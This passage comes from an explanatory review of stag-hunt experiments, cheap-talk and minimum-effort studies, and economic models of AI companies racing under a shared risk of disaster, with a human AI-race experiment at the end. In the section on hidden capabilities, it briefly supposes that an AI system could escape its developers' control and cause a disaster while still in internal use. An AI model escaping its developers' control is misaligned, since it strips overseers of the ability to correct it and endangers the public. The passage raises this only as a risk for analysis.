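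Both ways of lowering the threshold by changing payoffs worked. When a lone stag hunter got 40 points instead of 10, 84% of students chose stag in the last round. When the experimenters cut the payoff for choosing hare against a stag hunter from 65 points to 25, 57% did. Both changes bring the threshold down to about 44%, so protecting the player whose partner lets her down seems to have done more than penalising the partner. However, the 57% is an average over very different sessions, with one above 90% and another below 20%. Another game supports the same conclusion, because half the students chose stag in the last round despite a threshold of 80% when a lone stag hunter got 40 points.

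The threshold is therefore a useful but incomplete guide. Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In games where hare was risk-dominant, nobody chose stag by the eighth round in some sessions, while everybody did in others. Students also chose stag more often when they played a single game than sixteen side by side.

In 2001, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three games that had the same 80% threshold but different penalties for choosing wrongly. Students settled on hare more often when the penalties were larger. In *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, Dubois and colleagues (2012) questioned whether the larger penalties were the cause, because the games had also differed in how widely the payoffs from stag varied compared with the payoffs from hare. When they held this relative variation constant,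 larger penalties had no effect. Many more students chose hare when the penalties stayed the same but stag was relatively riskier.

### What promises are worth

One simple remedy is to let players communicate before they choose. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested this with a game in which the safe choice always earned 800 points, joint cooperation earned each player 1,000, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs who could not communicate never both cooperated. When one player could make a nonbinding announcement of their choice beforehand, both cooperated 53% of the time, and when both players could, 90% of the time.

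In that game, though, nobody had a reason to lie, because a player who meant to take the 800 points got them whatever the other did. Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate carries no information when a defector also prefers the other to cooperate. In his example, two cooperators get 9 each and two defectors get 7 each, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who intends to cooperate will promise to do so, but so will a player who intends to defect, because he gets 8 if the other believes him and 7 if not. This argument changed Harsanyi's mind about payoff dominance.

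Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin found Aumann's argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. A player who expects the other to believe her promise does best to keep it, since she then gets 9 instead of 8. Belief in promises can therefore sustain itself, as can disbelief. Farrell added that the order of events might matter, because Aumann's argument is compelling if a player decides what to do before she decides what to say, but less clearly so if she speaks first.

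In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona. Most of them played one of three stag hunts with Aumann's structure and thresholds of two thirds, five sixths and seven eighths. In each round, one member of each pair could send the other a written note about her own choice. Players changed partners after each round. In some sessions, the sender had to commit to her choice before writing the note. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma.

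| Game and procedure | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

Aumann's conclusion fails when players send their message before choosing. They kept their promises 94% of the time and receivers were right to trust them, even in the game with the highest threshold. When players chose first, the results varied by group. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating almost entirely and two remained mixed. The logic of the game is the same in both orders, so the difference must come from how people think about a promise when they know the sender has already chosen. A company that endorses a slowdown after settling its development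 plans is in much the same position as the senders who chose first.

Clark, Kay and Sefton got less encouraging results when they let both players send messages in a game with Aumann's structure and a threshold of seven eighths. Players promised to cooperate 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both had promised, they cooperated only half the time. In a repeat of Cooper and colleagues' game, where a defector gained nothing by lying, players who had both promised cooperated 96% of the time. The contrast suggests that Aumann identified a real weakness in promises, although they still helped somewhat. When Charness used the same payoffs with one-way written notes, however, 84% of pairs cooperated. He could not determine why, but suggested that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more believable than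 a message on a screen, or that the students in Barcelona expected more of each other.

Talk is also less effective in large groups, according to the earlier experiments that Weber reviewed.

### Recovering from a bad start

A group that is already stuck needs its members to move together. Brandts and Cooper tested whether a change in rewards could make this happen in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004, published 2006). They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into "firms" of four. Each student chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task and gave up 5 points for each hour. Everyone in the firm then received a bonus for each hour worked by the member who did least. For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 points an hour, so an extra hour was worthwhile only if the chance that all three colleagues would match it was at least 5/6, which requires about 94% confidence in each. As the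 experimenters intended, most firms failed to coordinate, and by round ten at least one member was working zero hours in 45 of the 58 firms.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in 48 of the firms, and 33 of these had a higher minimum ten rounds later. In the other firms, they announced the same bonus again, and the minimum did not improve. Of the 38 firms that had been at zero before their bonus was raised, 15 had all four members at 40 hours by round 20, and 11 were still at zero.

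Larger raises worked no better than small ones. A bonus of 8 lowers the threshold to 5/8 and a bonus of 14 lowers it to 5/14, so the larger raise should have made cooperation much easier. But only 7 of the 24 failed firms with the largest bonus had every member at 40 hours by round 20, compared with 8 of the 14 with smaller bonuses. Brandts and Cooper concluded that the raise worked mainly as a signal. Every member saw it and knew the others had seen it, so it gave them all an occasion to try again. Some members immediately increased their effort by 20 hours or more, and firms with more such members tended to do better. This is consistent with the strong effect of payoffs at Brown, because those students met a new partner every round and had no joint failure to recover from.

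The experimenters later cut the bonus from 14 back to 6 in ten firms, eight of which had a minimum effort above zero at the time. In two of the eight, effort didn't change. In the other six, somebody reduced their effort. The rest of the members held steady in two of those firms, and the minimum recovered. In the other four, at least one more member cut back and the firm settled at a lower level. A temporary reward can therefore have a lasting effect, but it helps if the members tolerate a lapse. If they had played Skyrms's Trigger strategy, retaliating forever after one betrayal, no firm would have recovered from a lapse.

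The students in van Huyck's large groups lost all their gains when effort became costly again. Their groups were about four times as large as the four-person firms, and in at least one group someone had not raised their effort even while it was free. They also learned only the lowest choice, whereas members of the firms saw everyone's effort after each round. Brandts and Cooper found that firms were much less likely to recover when members saw only the minimum. A member who can see that two colleagues have started working harder has a reason to join them before the minimum rises.

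Knez and Simester found some evidence outside the laboratory, at Continental Airlines in the mid-1990s, where a late departure at one gate could delay flights across the network. The company introduced an incentive scheme to improve on-time arrival. Knez and Simester credited much of its success to its covering the whole company, which let employees expect colleagues elsewhere to make the same effort.

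### Starting small

Since pairs nearly always succeed and large groups nearly always fail, Weber tried growing large groups from pairs. Each session had 12 students and used almost the same payoffs as van Huyck's game. In five control sessions all 12 played from the start, and none ended with a minimum above 1. In the other sessions two students played alone for several rounds while the rest received a fixed payment to wait. The others then joined on a schedule everyone knew in advance, and all 12 were playing by the last few of the 22 rounds.

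In some of these sessions the newcomers had watched every earlier result, and the players knew it. Several of these groups kept a minimum above 1 at full size, and at least one kept it at 7. In other sessions the newcomers had waited in another room and didn't know the earlier results, and none of those groups did better than the controls. Growth therefore helped only when newcomers knew the group's history and the existing members knew that they did, and even then it didn't always help. Weber's mathematical model also predicts that groups with informed newcomers will do better if they grow more slowly.

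### From students to firms

The sums in these experiments were small. Students in Texas could earn between about $6 and $35 in two hours, and a student who trusted the wrong people lost $1.20 and played again a few minutes later, but a company that pauses alone could permanently lose its place in the market. The research on larger penalties also used small sums, so it doesn't show how people behave when one mistake could ruin them.

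Much of the success also came from repetition, which let permanent partners teach each other and the firms of four recover over several rounds. Developers in a race that is decided once would have no later rounds in which to do this. In the Brown game with the companies' threshold, 44% of students chose stag in the first round, so two students picked at random would both have chosen it only about one time in five.

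Promises depend less on repetition, since Charness's players changed partners and cooperated at high rates almost from the start. But his players knew from the payoff table whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and companies do not know this about their rivals. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to have either kind of payoffs, and the rival promises to pause. If companies behaved like Charness's students, the promise would raise the chance that the rival has stag hunt payoffs only from 50% to about 55%, because most players promise to cooperate in either game. The rival would have about a 56% chance of keeping its promise. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so the company would race.

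The experimenters also announced every result truthfully and at once. Companies can conceal what they are developing, and a rival may take months to find out. If so, companies may be more like Weber's uninformed newcomers than his informed ones.

Gradual growth would also be harder for AI companies because those outside an agreement would keep developing, whereas the students waiting to join Weber's groups could not harm the players. If two of the five companies in the first section's example paused together while the other three raced, each of the two would get nothing. A small agreement can grow as Weber's groups did only if its first members would rather keep to it than race, even while outsiders continue developing AI, or if somebody compensates them until the others join.

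Continental's management could offer an incentive to all its employees at once, and the experimenters could do the same for their firms. Competing AI companies have no common employer that could do this. A government could reward or penalise all the companies under its jurisdiction, but a company abroad would need an incentive from its own government or from a treaty.

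## Two economic models of firms that race under a shared risk of disaster

Formal models of AI races go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random, and each team chooses once how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Suppose capability and care both range from 0 to 1, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is higher than for two teams that don't, at 67%,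 because a leader with a rival close behind takes less care in order to stay ahead.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the same model to study a pledge by firms to give away much of the profit if they win. The pledge can be written to bind only if every firm signs, so no firm risks anything by signing early. The pledge reduces what a firm gains by winning, so firms take more care. In both papers, though, each firm chooses its level of care only once, so it cannot stop, see whether its rivals stop too, and respond.

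### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* adds time to the model. Two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed, and each chooses when to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning money from the technology it has already built. Its profit per unit of time (flow profit) rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's advances.

Until both firms stop developing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits forever. The disaster hazard is the rate at which this can happen, so a hazard of 10% a year means roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A firm that stops alone therefore remains exposed to disaster while losing ground to its rival.

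Once its rival has stopped, a firm that continues for another month raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. It should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the hazard, which is the chance of that loss. If progress raises profit by 30% a year, the firm continues at a hazard of 20% a year and stops at 40%. Its patience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits. The one-shot test applied to the Davos statements compared the whole prize with the whole danger of winning it. Here the firm compares gain and hazard at every moment, so the answer can change during the race.

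### From deadlock to stag hunt

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant and profits grow exponentially. Suppose, for example, that a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 20% a year. If both firms continue, each firm's profit grows by 10% a year.

Below a hazard of 10%, both firms would rather continue together than stop together, so they are in a deadlock. Between 10% and 30%, both would rather stop together, but if one stopped, the other would continue because its 30% annual growth would outweigh the hazard, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 30%, a firm wants to stop if its rival has stopped. If its rival will never stop, it prefers to continue, because stopping would give up the 30% growth without reducing the danger. The firms are then in a stag hunt.

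The table shows the payoffs, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit, if each firm must either stop now or race forever. Future profits are discounted at 30% a year. That rate is high, but a much lower one would make the lone racer's payoff in the first row infinite. The discount rate affects the payoffs and the trust thresholds but not the 10% and 30% cutoffs.

| Hazard per year | Both stop | Lone racer | Both race | Lone stopper | Game | Trust threshold |
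|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.33 | 20.00 | 4.00 | 1.82 | Deadlock | None |
| 20% | 3.33 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.43 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 40% | 3.33 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.11 | Stag hunt | 40% |
| 60% | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.91 | Stag hunt | 17% |

In general, let *a* be the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and *b* the proportional loss from its rival's. The game is a deadlock when the hazard is below *a* − *b*, a prisoner's dilemma when it is between *a* − *b* and *a*, and a stag hunt when it is above *a*. Fudenberg and Koh give only the cutoff at *a*, which separates a problem of competition from a problem of coordination. The lower cutoff, *a* − *b*, follows from their formula for the value of a coordinated stop.

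The prisoner's dilemma range is the range of hazards at which both firms regret the race but neither would end it. Its width is *b*, so it is wider when the firms do each other more damage. The hazard at which a firm would follow its rival in stopping depends on what the firm gains from its own progress, so greater damage does not raise it.

### How far the race goes

If the hazard rises as the technology advances, the firms can pass through all three games. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles every year, with profits as before. The firms are in a deadlock for the first year, then in a prisoner's dilemma until the hazard reaches 30%, about two years and seven months from the start. After that, they are in a stag hunt.

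Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that both firms' rationality is common knowledge. They prove that in every equilibrium the frontier ends up between two limits. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it thought its rival would stay at its current level. This is the most optimistic belief a firm could reasonably hold about the profits from continuing, so if a firm with that belief would stop, any firm would want both to stop.

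The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.

The proof that neither firm races past the upper limit works backwards from the last firm still racing. Suppose firm A has stopped at the limit. A will not advance again, so firm B does best to stop at once. If both firms are still racing when they reach the limit, A therefore knows that B will stop once it sees A stop. Continuing would be worse for A than this joint stop even if B advanced no further, and worse still if B kept advancing.

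The argument works for any number of firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow. A stag hunt normally has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one, but here the bad one disappears because a firm can show that it has stopped, instead of promising to stop, and cannot later change its mind.

In the example, the two limits coincide at a hazard of 30%, because a firm's proportional gain is 30% whatever technology its rival has. But both firms would have been better off stopping together at 10%, a year into the race. If they reach 10% without a disaster and keep racing, they run a 25% chance of one before they reach 30%. Perfect information therefore solves the stag hunt but not the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

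Rivalry can raise the upper limit. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology. Suppose the prize grows by 20% a year. If each firm always gets half, both stop when the hazard reaches 20%. If a lead of one year's progress gives a firm about 60% of the prize, the upper limit on the hazard doubles to 40%. In some equilibria, one firm stops early and the other continues for a while, but both stop before the upper limit.

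### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During that time, the firm that stopped loses profit to its rival and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, no firm gains by stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so the outcome again depends on which equilibrium the firms reach.

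With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 40%, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is at least three years and four months. At a hazard of 60%, the delay must be at least about five and a half years. A greater hazard makes a firm more willing to stop first because it lowers the value of racing forever.

If the average delay is below the cutoff, the firms in this example always stop eventually. But each would like the other to stop first, so they may play a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. The wait is limited because the advantage of stopping second lasts only until the other firm's stop is noticed, while every month of joint racing harms both firms. When detection is fast, they overshoot the upper limit by an expected distance that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

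### Doubts about the rival, and why faster detection can hurt

The last complication in *Racing to Ruin* is that a firm may face a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy" type, and they call each firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust." They study the effects of trust when profits are exponential and the hazard is constant and high enough to make the game a stag hunt.

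Two rational firms can coordinate by stopping together on a known date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice and follow. If they plan to stop together, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A firm that stops first needs to be confident that its rival is rational and will notice soon.

If trust is low, every equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, there is one equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which they race forever. Neither firm will stop first, but each will stop on a known date if it expects the other to do the same. At high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the other firm would otherwise be too likely to keep racing. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper bound that shrinks with the square of the odds that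 a rival is rational.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes a joint stop harder to sustain, because a firm that waits for proof loses less by waiting when the proof comes sooner.

Suppose the hazard is 40% and each firm in the example thinks there is a 55% chance that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three ranges for the average delay.

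| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 3 years | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Between 16 months and 3 years | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| Less than 16 months | They may still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper bound |

Cutting the delay from four years to two would therefore eliminate the only good equilibrium. At four years, waiting for proof is so harmful to a firm that it would rather stop on the agreed date. At two years, waiting does little enough harm to tempt each firm, but the delay is still too long for either to stop first. Cutting the delay to one month would help a great deal, because the chance that two rational firms race forever would be at most 9%. The firms would still face disaster if either were the type that never stops.

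Detection cannot fully replace trust. In this example, if each firm thinks its rival is less than 25% likely to be rational, the firms race forever in every equilibrium, however fast detection is. For them to stop together on a known date, each must think its rival is at least 50% likely to be rational. The threshold in the table of payoffs was only 40% at the same hazard, but there a firm could only stop immediately or never. A firm that can also delay its stop has a better alternative to cooperating, so it needs more confidence in its rival to cooperate.

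### Changing speed instead of stopping

A company that slows down can usually speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can switch at any time to any speed from zero to full speed. A threshold for safety from technological disaster advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for.

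The firms face a disaster hazard only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard may increase with how far above it the frontier is. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, the danger continues after both firms stop, until safety catches up with the technology they have already built.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they are a little beyond it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, while the leader either waits or continues, whichever benefits it more. The follower's catching up adds no danger in this model because the hazard depends only on the frontier.

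Suppose progress affects profit as before, safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The model then has three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Equilibrium | Firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| 5% to 15% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 15% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

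Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. If the hazard is below the 5% difference, both firms do better racing together than pacing together, and the game is a deadlock. The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. By slowing to half speed, the leader gives up growth of 15% a year but removes the danger for as long as its rival is behind, so the cutoff is 15%.

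In general, if safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*. When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

The middle region is a stag hunt, since both firms prefer pacing but will race if they expect the other to. There is no region in which a prisoner's dilemma forces them to race. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped can do nothing if its rival carries on. In this model, it can start racing again as soon as its rival pulls ahead, so the rival gains no lasting lead and gets only what it would from a joint race. Skyrms's Trigger strategy turned a repeated prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in much the same way. Being able to restart makes a slowdown easier to sustain here, although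 in *Racing to Ruin* a stop was convincing because the firm could not restart.

An agreement to pace may also fail because it comes too late, even between firms that trust each other. At a hazard of 10%, two equally advanced firms that have passed the threshold will pause if their lead over safety is less than about nine months of full-speed progress, which safety takes about 18 months to cover. If they are further ahead, they race forever under the pacing profile, because a pause would mean a long wait without growth while the danger remained.

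### Why faster safety progress may not be enough

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. At a constant hazard of 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria when safety advances at half of full speed. When safety advances at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a 10% hazard.

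This depends on the danger jumping to 10% as soon as the firms cross the threshold. If the danger starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed. Faster safety progress makes racing less profitable, but it also makes it less dangerous because racing firms move past the threshold more slowly. Neither effect fully outweighs the other.

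Here one unit of distance is how far a firm gets in a year at full speed, and the discount rate is still 30%. When safety advances at half of full speed, racing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by no more than about 14 percentage points per unit of distance. As safety approaches full speed, that limit falls only to 6 points. More safety research therefore helps, but the firms may still need some way to coordinate.

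### Hidden capabilities

Companies often have more capable models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a capability is deployed, rivals can't see it and it creates neither profit nor danger. The delay means a firm could agree to pace and then race in secret. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capability, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead of half a year's full-speed progress. It keeps that lead when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

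In the middle region, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers, the longest delay they can tolerate is about two and a half years at a hazard of 10%, but only five months at 6%. At hazards below 5%, pacing fails however short the delay, and at 15% or more the firms can sustain it with any delay. Joint racing is also an equilibrium for any delay, so even complete openness doesn't guarantee pacing.

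Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company, could shorten the delay by reporting on progress before deployment. In this model a shorter delay never makes pacing harder. This differs from *Racing to Ruin* partly because neither firm here worries that the other will race regardless, so neither needs to wait for proof of which kind of rival it faces.

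The content of evaluators' reports may also matter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information raised the risk because it let a leader see how close its rival was. Evidence that a rival is keeping to the agreed pace supports restraint, but a detailed account of the rival's capabilities could reveal that it is about to take the lead. An evaluator might do better to confirm that a company is within an agreed limit than to publish exactly what the company has built.

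The assumption that a model is harmless before deployment is also questionable. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could cause a disaster while still in internal use. A firm that raced in secret would therefore face the danger sooner, and its rival would too, without knowing it. The firm would have less to gain from cheating, but its cheating would do more harm to its rival.

### Two firms, a known hazard and profit alone

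Both papers analyse a race between two firms. The proof for instantly visible stops extends to any number of firms, but the results about delays and doubts do not automatically extend. Doubts also add up as the number of rivals grows, as they did for the company with four rivals in the first section. To be even 55% confident that all four are rational, a firm in that position must think each one is about 86% likely to be rational.

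Extra firms may also add to the danger directly. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise with the number of firms still developing. The upper limit then depends on the hazard created by a single remaining firm, because the proof starts with the last firm to stop. A race among five firms could therefore be very dangerous and still continue if the danger from one firm alone would not make that firm stop.

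The assumption that everybody knows the hazard is harder to defend, since company leaders disagree about the danger. In the constant-hazard example, a firm that puts the hazard at 20% would never stop, because it expects its profits to grow by 30%. This firm would look exactly like the "crazy" type to a rival that puts the hazard at 40%, though it is acting rationally given its own estimate. Doubt about whether a rival is rational can therefore represent doubt about how dangerous the rival thinks AI is. Shared evidence about the danger could raise trust in this sense even if the firms learned nothing about each other's projects.

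Firms in the models also learn nothing about the hazard as they race. Real developers might see accidents or near misses that persuade them to stop sooner, or they might take a few years without an accident as evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

*Racing to Ruin* optimistically assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a version in which the hazard stays at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. The decision to stop then depends on how quickly further progress would increase the hazard. If the hazard is constant, a firm never stops, because stopping does nothing to reduce it. In the example where the hazard doubles every year, the firms stop by the time it reaches about 23%, earlier than they would if the danger ended with development. But they then face a hazard of up to 23% a year indefinitely, so a disaster will still happen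 eventually.

Firms in both models care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because they would lose their future profits. This is why even a monopolist in the example would continue until the hazard reached 30% a year, which almost anyone else would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms cared about the harm to society. By the same comparison of gain and hazard, a firm that considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing its own profits would stop at a hazard of about 3% a year once its rival had stopped.

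Other motives have the opposite effect. A founder who wants to be the first to build a superhuman AI, or a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival state, gains more from progress than profit alone. If this extra gain raised the value of a firm's own progress from 30% to 50% a year, the hazard would have to exceed 50% before the firm would stop when its rival did.

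## People and language models playing an AI race game

Two studies tested what players do when the faster way of developing a technology can also ruin them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to race one another. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then gave the same game to language models. By contrast, the laboratory stag hunts described earlier include no technological disaster, and the firms in the economic models always weigh the danger correctly.

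### The rules

Two players each run a company. In every round, each chooses Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice for that round. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The companies divide 4 units of revenue a round in proportion to their speed, and a company that chooses Safe pays 1 unit for its precautions. This gives the following earnings per round, with the player's first and the rival's second.

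| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. The company with the most steps at the end wins a prize of 100 units, and companies that tie split it.

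A winner that chose Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set in advance. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in half its rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. Players who tie face the same risk, but losers face none, and nobody loses anything from a rival's setback.

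"Safe" here means safe from technological failure. Unsafe development protects a player from exploitation, because a player who always chooses Safe against an unsafe rival is certain to lose the prize.

The game comes from an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Simulated developers in the model tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. When the prize was large and close and unsafe development was one and a half times as fast as safe development, most of them ignored safety unless the risk of a setback was above about 78%.

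### When safe play is stable

A single round of the game is a deadlock, since two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. The prize and the setback change this. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for players who choose either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race.

Two players who always play Safe tie, so each gets half the prize plus nine rounds of earnings, or 50 + 9 = 59. If one switches to Unsafe and avoids a setback, it wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 a round, or 100 + 21.6 = 121.6. With a maximum risk of *r*, its average payoff is 121.6(1 − *r*). This is less than 59 when *r* is above about 0.515, so both playing Safe is then an equilibrium.

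Two players who are always unsafe also tie, and each averages 68(1 − *r*). If one of them switches to Safe, it loses the race but keeps 0.6 a round, or 5.4 in total, with no risk, which is better only when *r* is above about 0.921. So only unsafe play is stable when *r* is below 0.515, both safe and unsafe play are stable between 0.515 and 0.921, and only safe play is stable above 0.921.

The lowest range contains two different games, because two safe players do better than two unsafe ones only when 59 > 68(1 − *r*), or when *r* is above about 0.13. The race is therefore a deadlock up to about 13%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 51.5%, and a stag hunt from 51.5% to 92.1%. The experiment used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

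| Maximum risk | Both safe | Lone unsafe player | Both unsafe | Lone safe player | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

At 60%, a player needs almost exactly as much trust as the companies in the first section's example. At 90%, a player should choose Safe even if the rival will almost certainly choose Unsafe. If people reasoned this way, they would play very differently at 60% than at 90%.

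### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Participants received £2 for taking part, plus a bonus based on their results, with the 100-unit prize worth another £2. They had to pass a comprehension test before racing and could not communicate with their rivals.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60%, and 56% when it was 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference.

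People played safe about a third of the time in the range where only unsafe play is stable. They did so slightly less than half the time in the range where both kinds are stable, even though the trust threshold fell from 68% to 3%. No group played above 92.1%, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when only safe play is stable.

The gap between 10% and the other two levels is also uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The raw gap was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

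Winners who often chose Unsafe tended to have rivals who did too, and this link was stronger at higher maximum risks. The 56% average may therefore combine pairs that settled into mostly safe play with pairs that settled into mostly unsafe play, as one would expect in a game with two equilibria.

Still, fixed pairs in the minimum-effort experiments nearly always reached the best outcome, while these pairs did not, even though they also stayed together for several rounds. One reason may be that a player can lose far more by setting an example in the race. A player who chooses Safe once while the rival chooses Unsafe falls half a step behind, and loses the whole prize if both make the same choices from then on.

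The same half step makes unconditional safety easy to exploit. A player could take one unsafe step against a rival who is always safe, then play safe for the other eight rounds. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback would be only 10%. The player could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players can use these strategies, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria are unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. The 60% race is a stag hunt only if players commit to Safe or Unsafe for the whole race.

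According to Pham and colleagues, the evolutionary version of this model predicts 99% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring its predictions close to the data only by making imitation very noisy. With their best-fitting settings, when a simulated player is paired with someone who earned 50 units more, the player copies that person only 62% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people were following these strategies.

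### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In one of the study's simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after Safe. To measure attitude to risk, the study had each participant pick one of six coin-toss gambles before the race, ranging from a sure payment to a large win or almost nothing. Those who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

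The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step further behind had about a third higher odds of switching to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In the simpler regression, which averages over these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

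The researchers turned to these exploratory analyses after their registered predictions had failed. Another regression allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. In that regression, the effect of the rival's last move was about half as large, and neither it nor the effect of trailing was quite significant. Part of what looks like retaliation may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

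Even if trailing players do take more risks, fear may not be the reason. Unsafe development earns more in every round, and under these rules it can hurt a trailing player only if that player catches up. A trailing AI company would not have this protection if its product could cause a disaster before the company took the lead.

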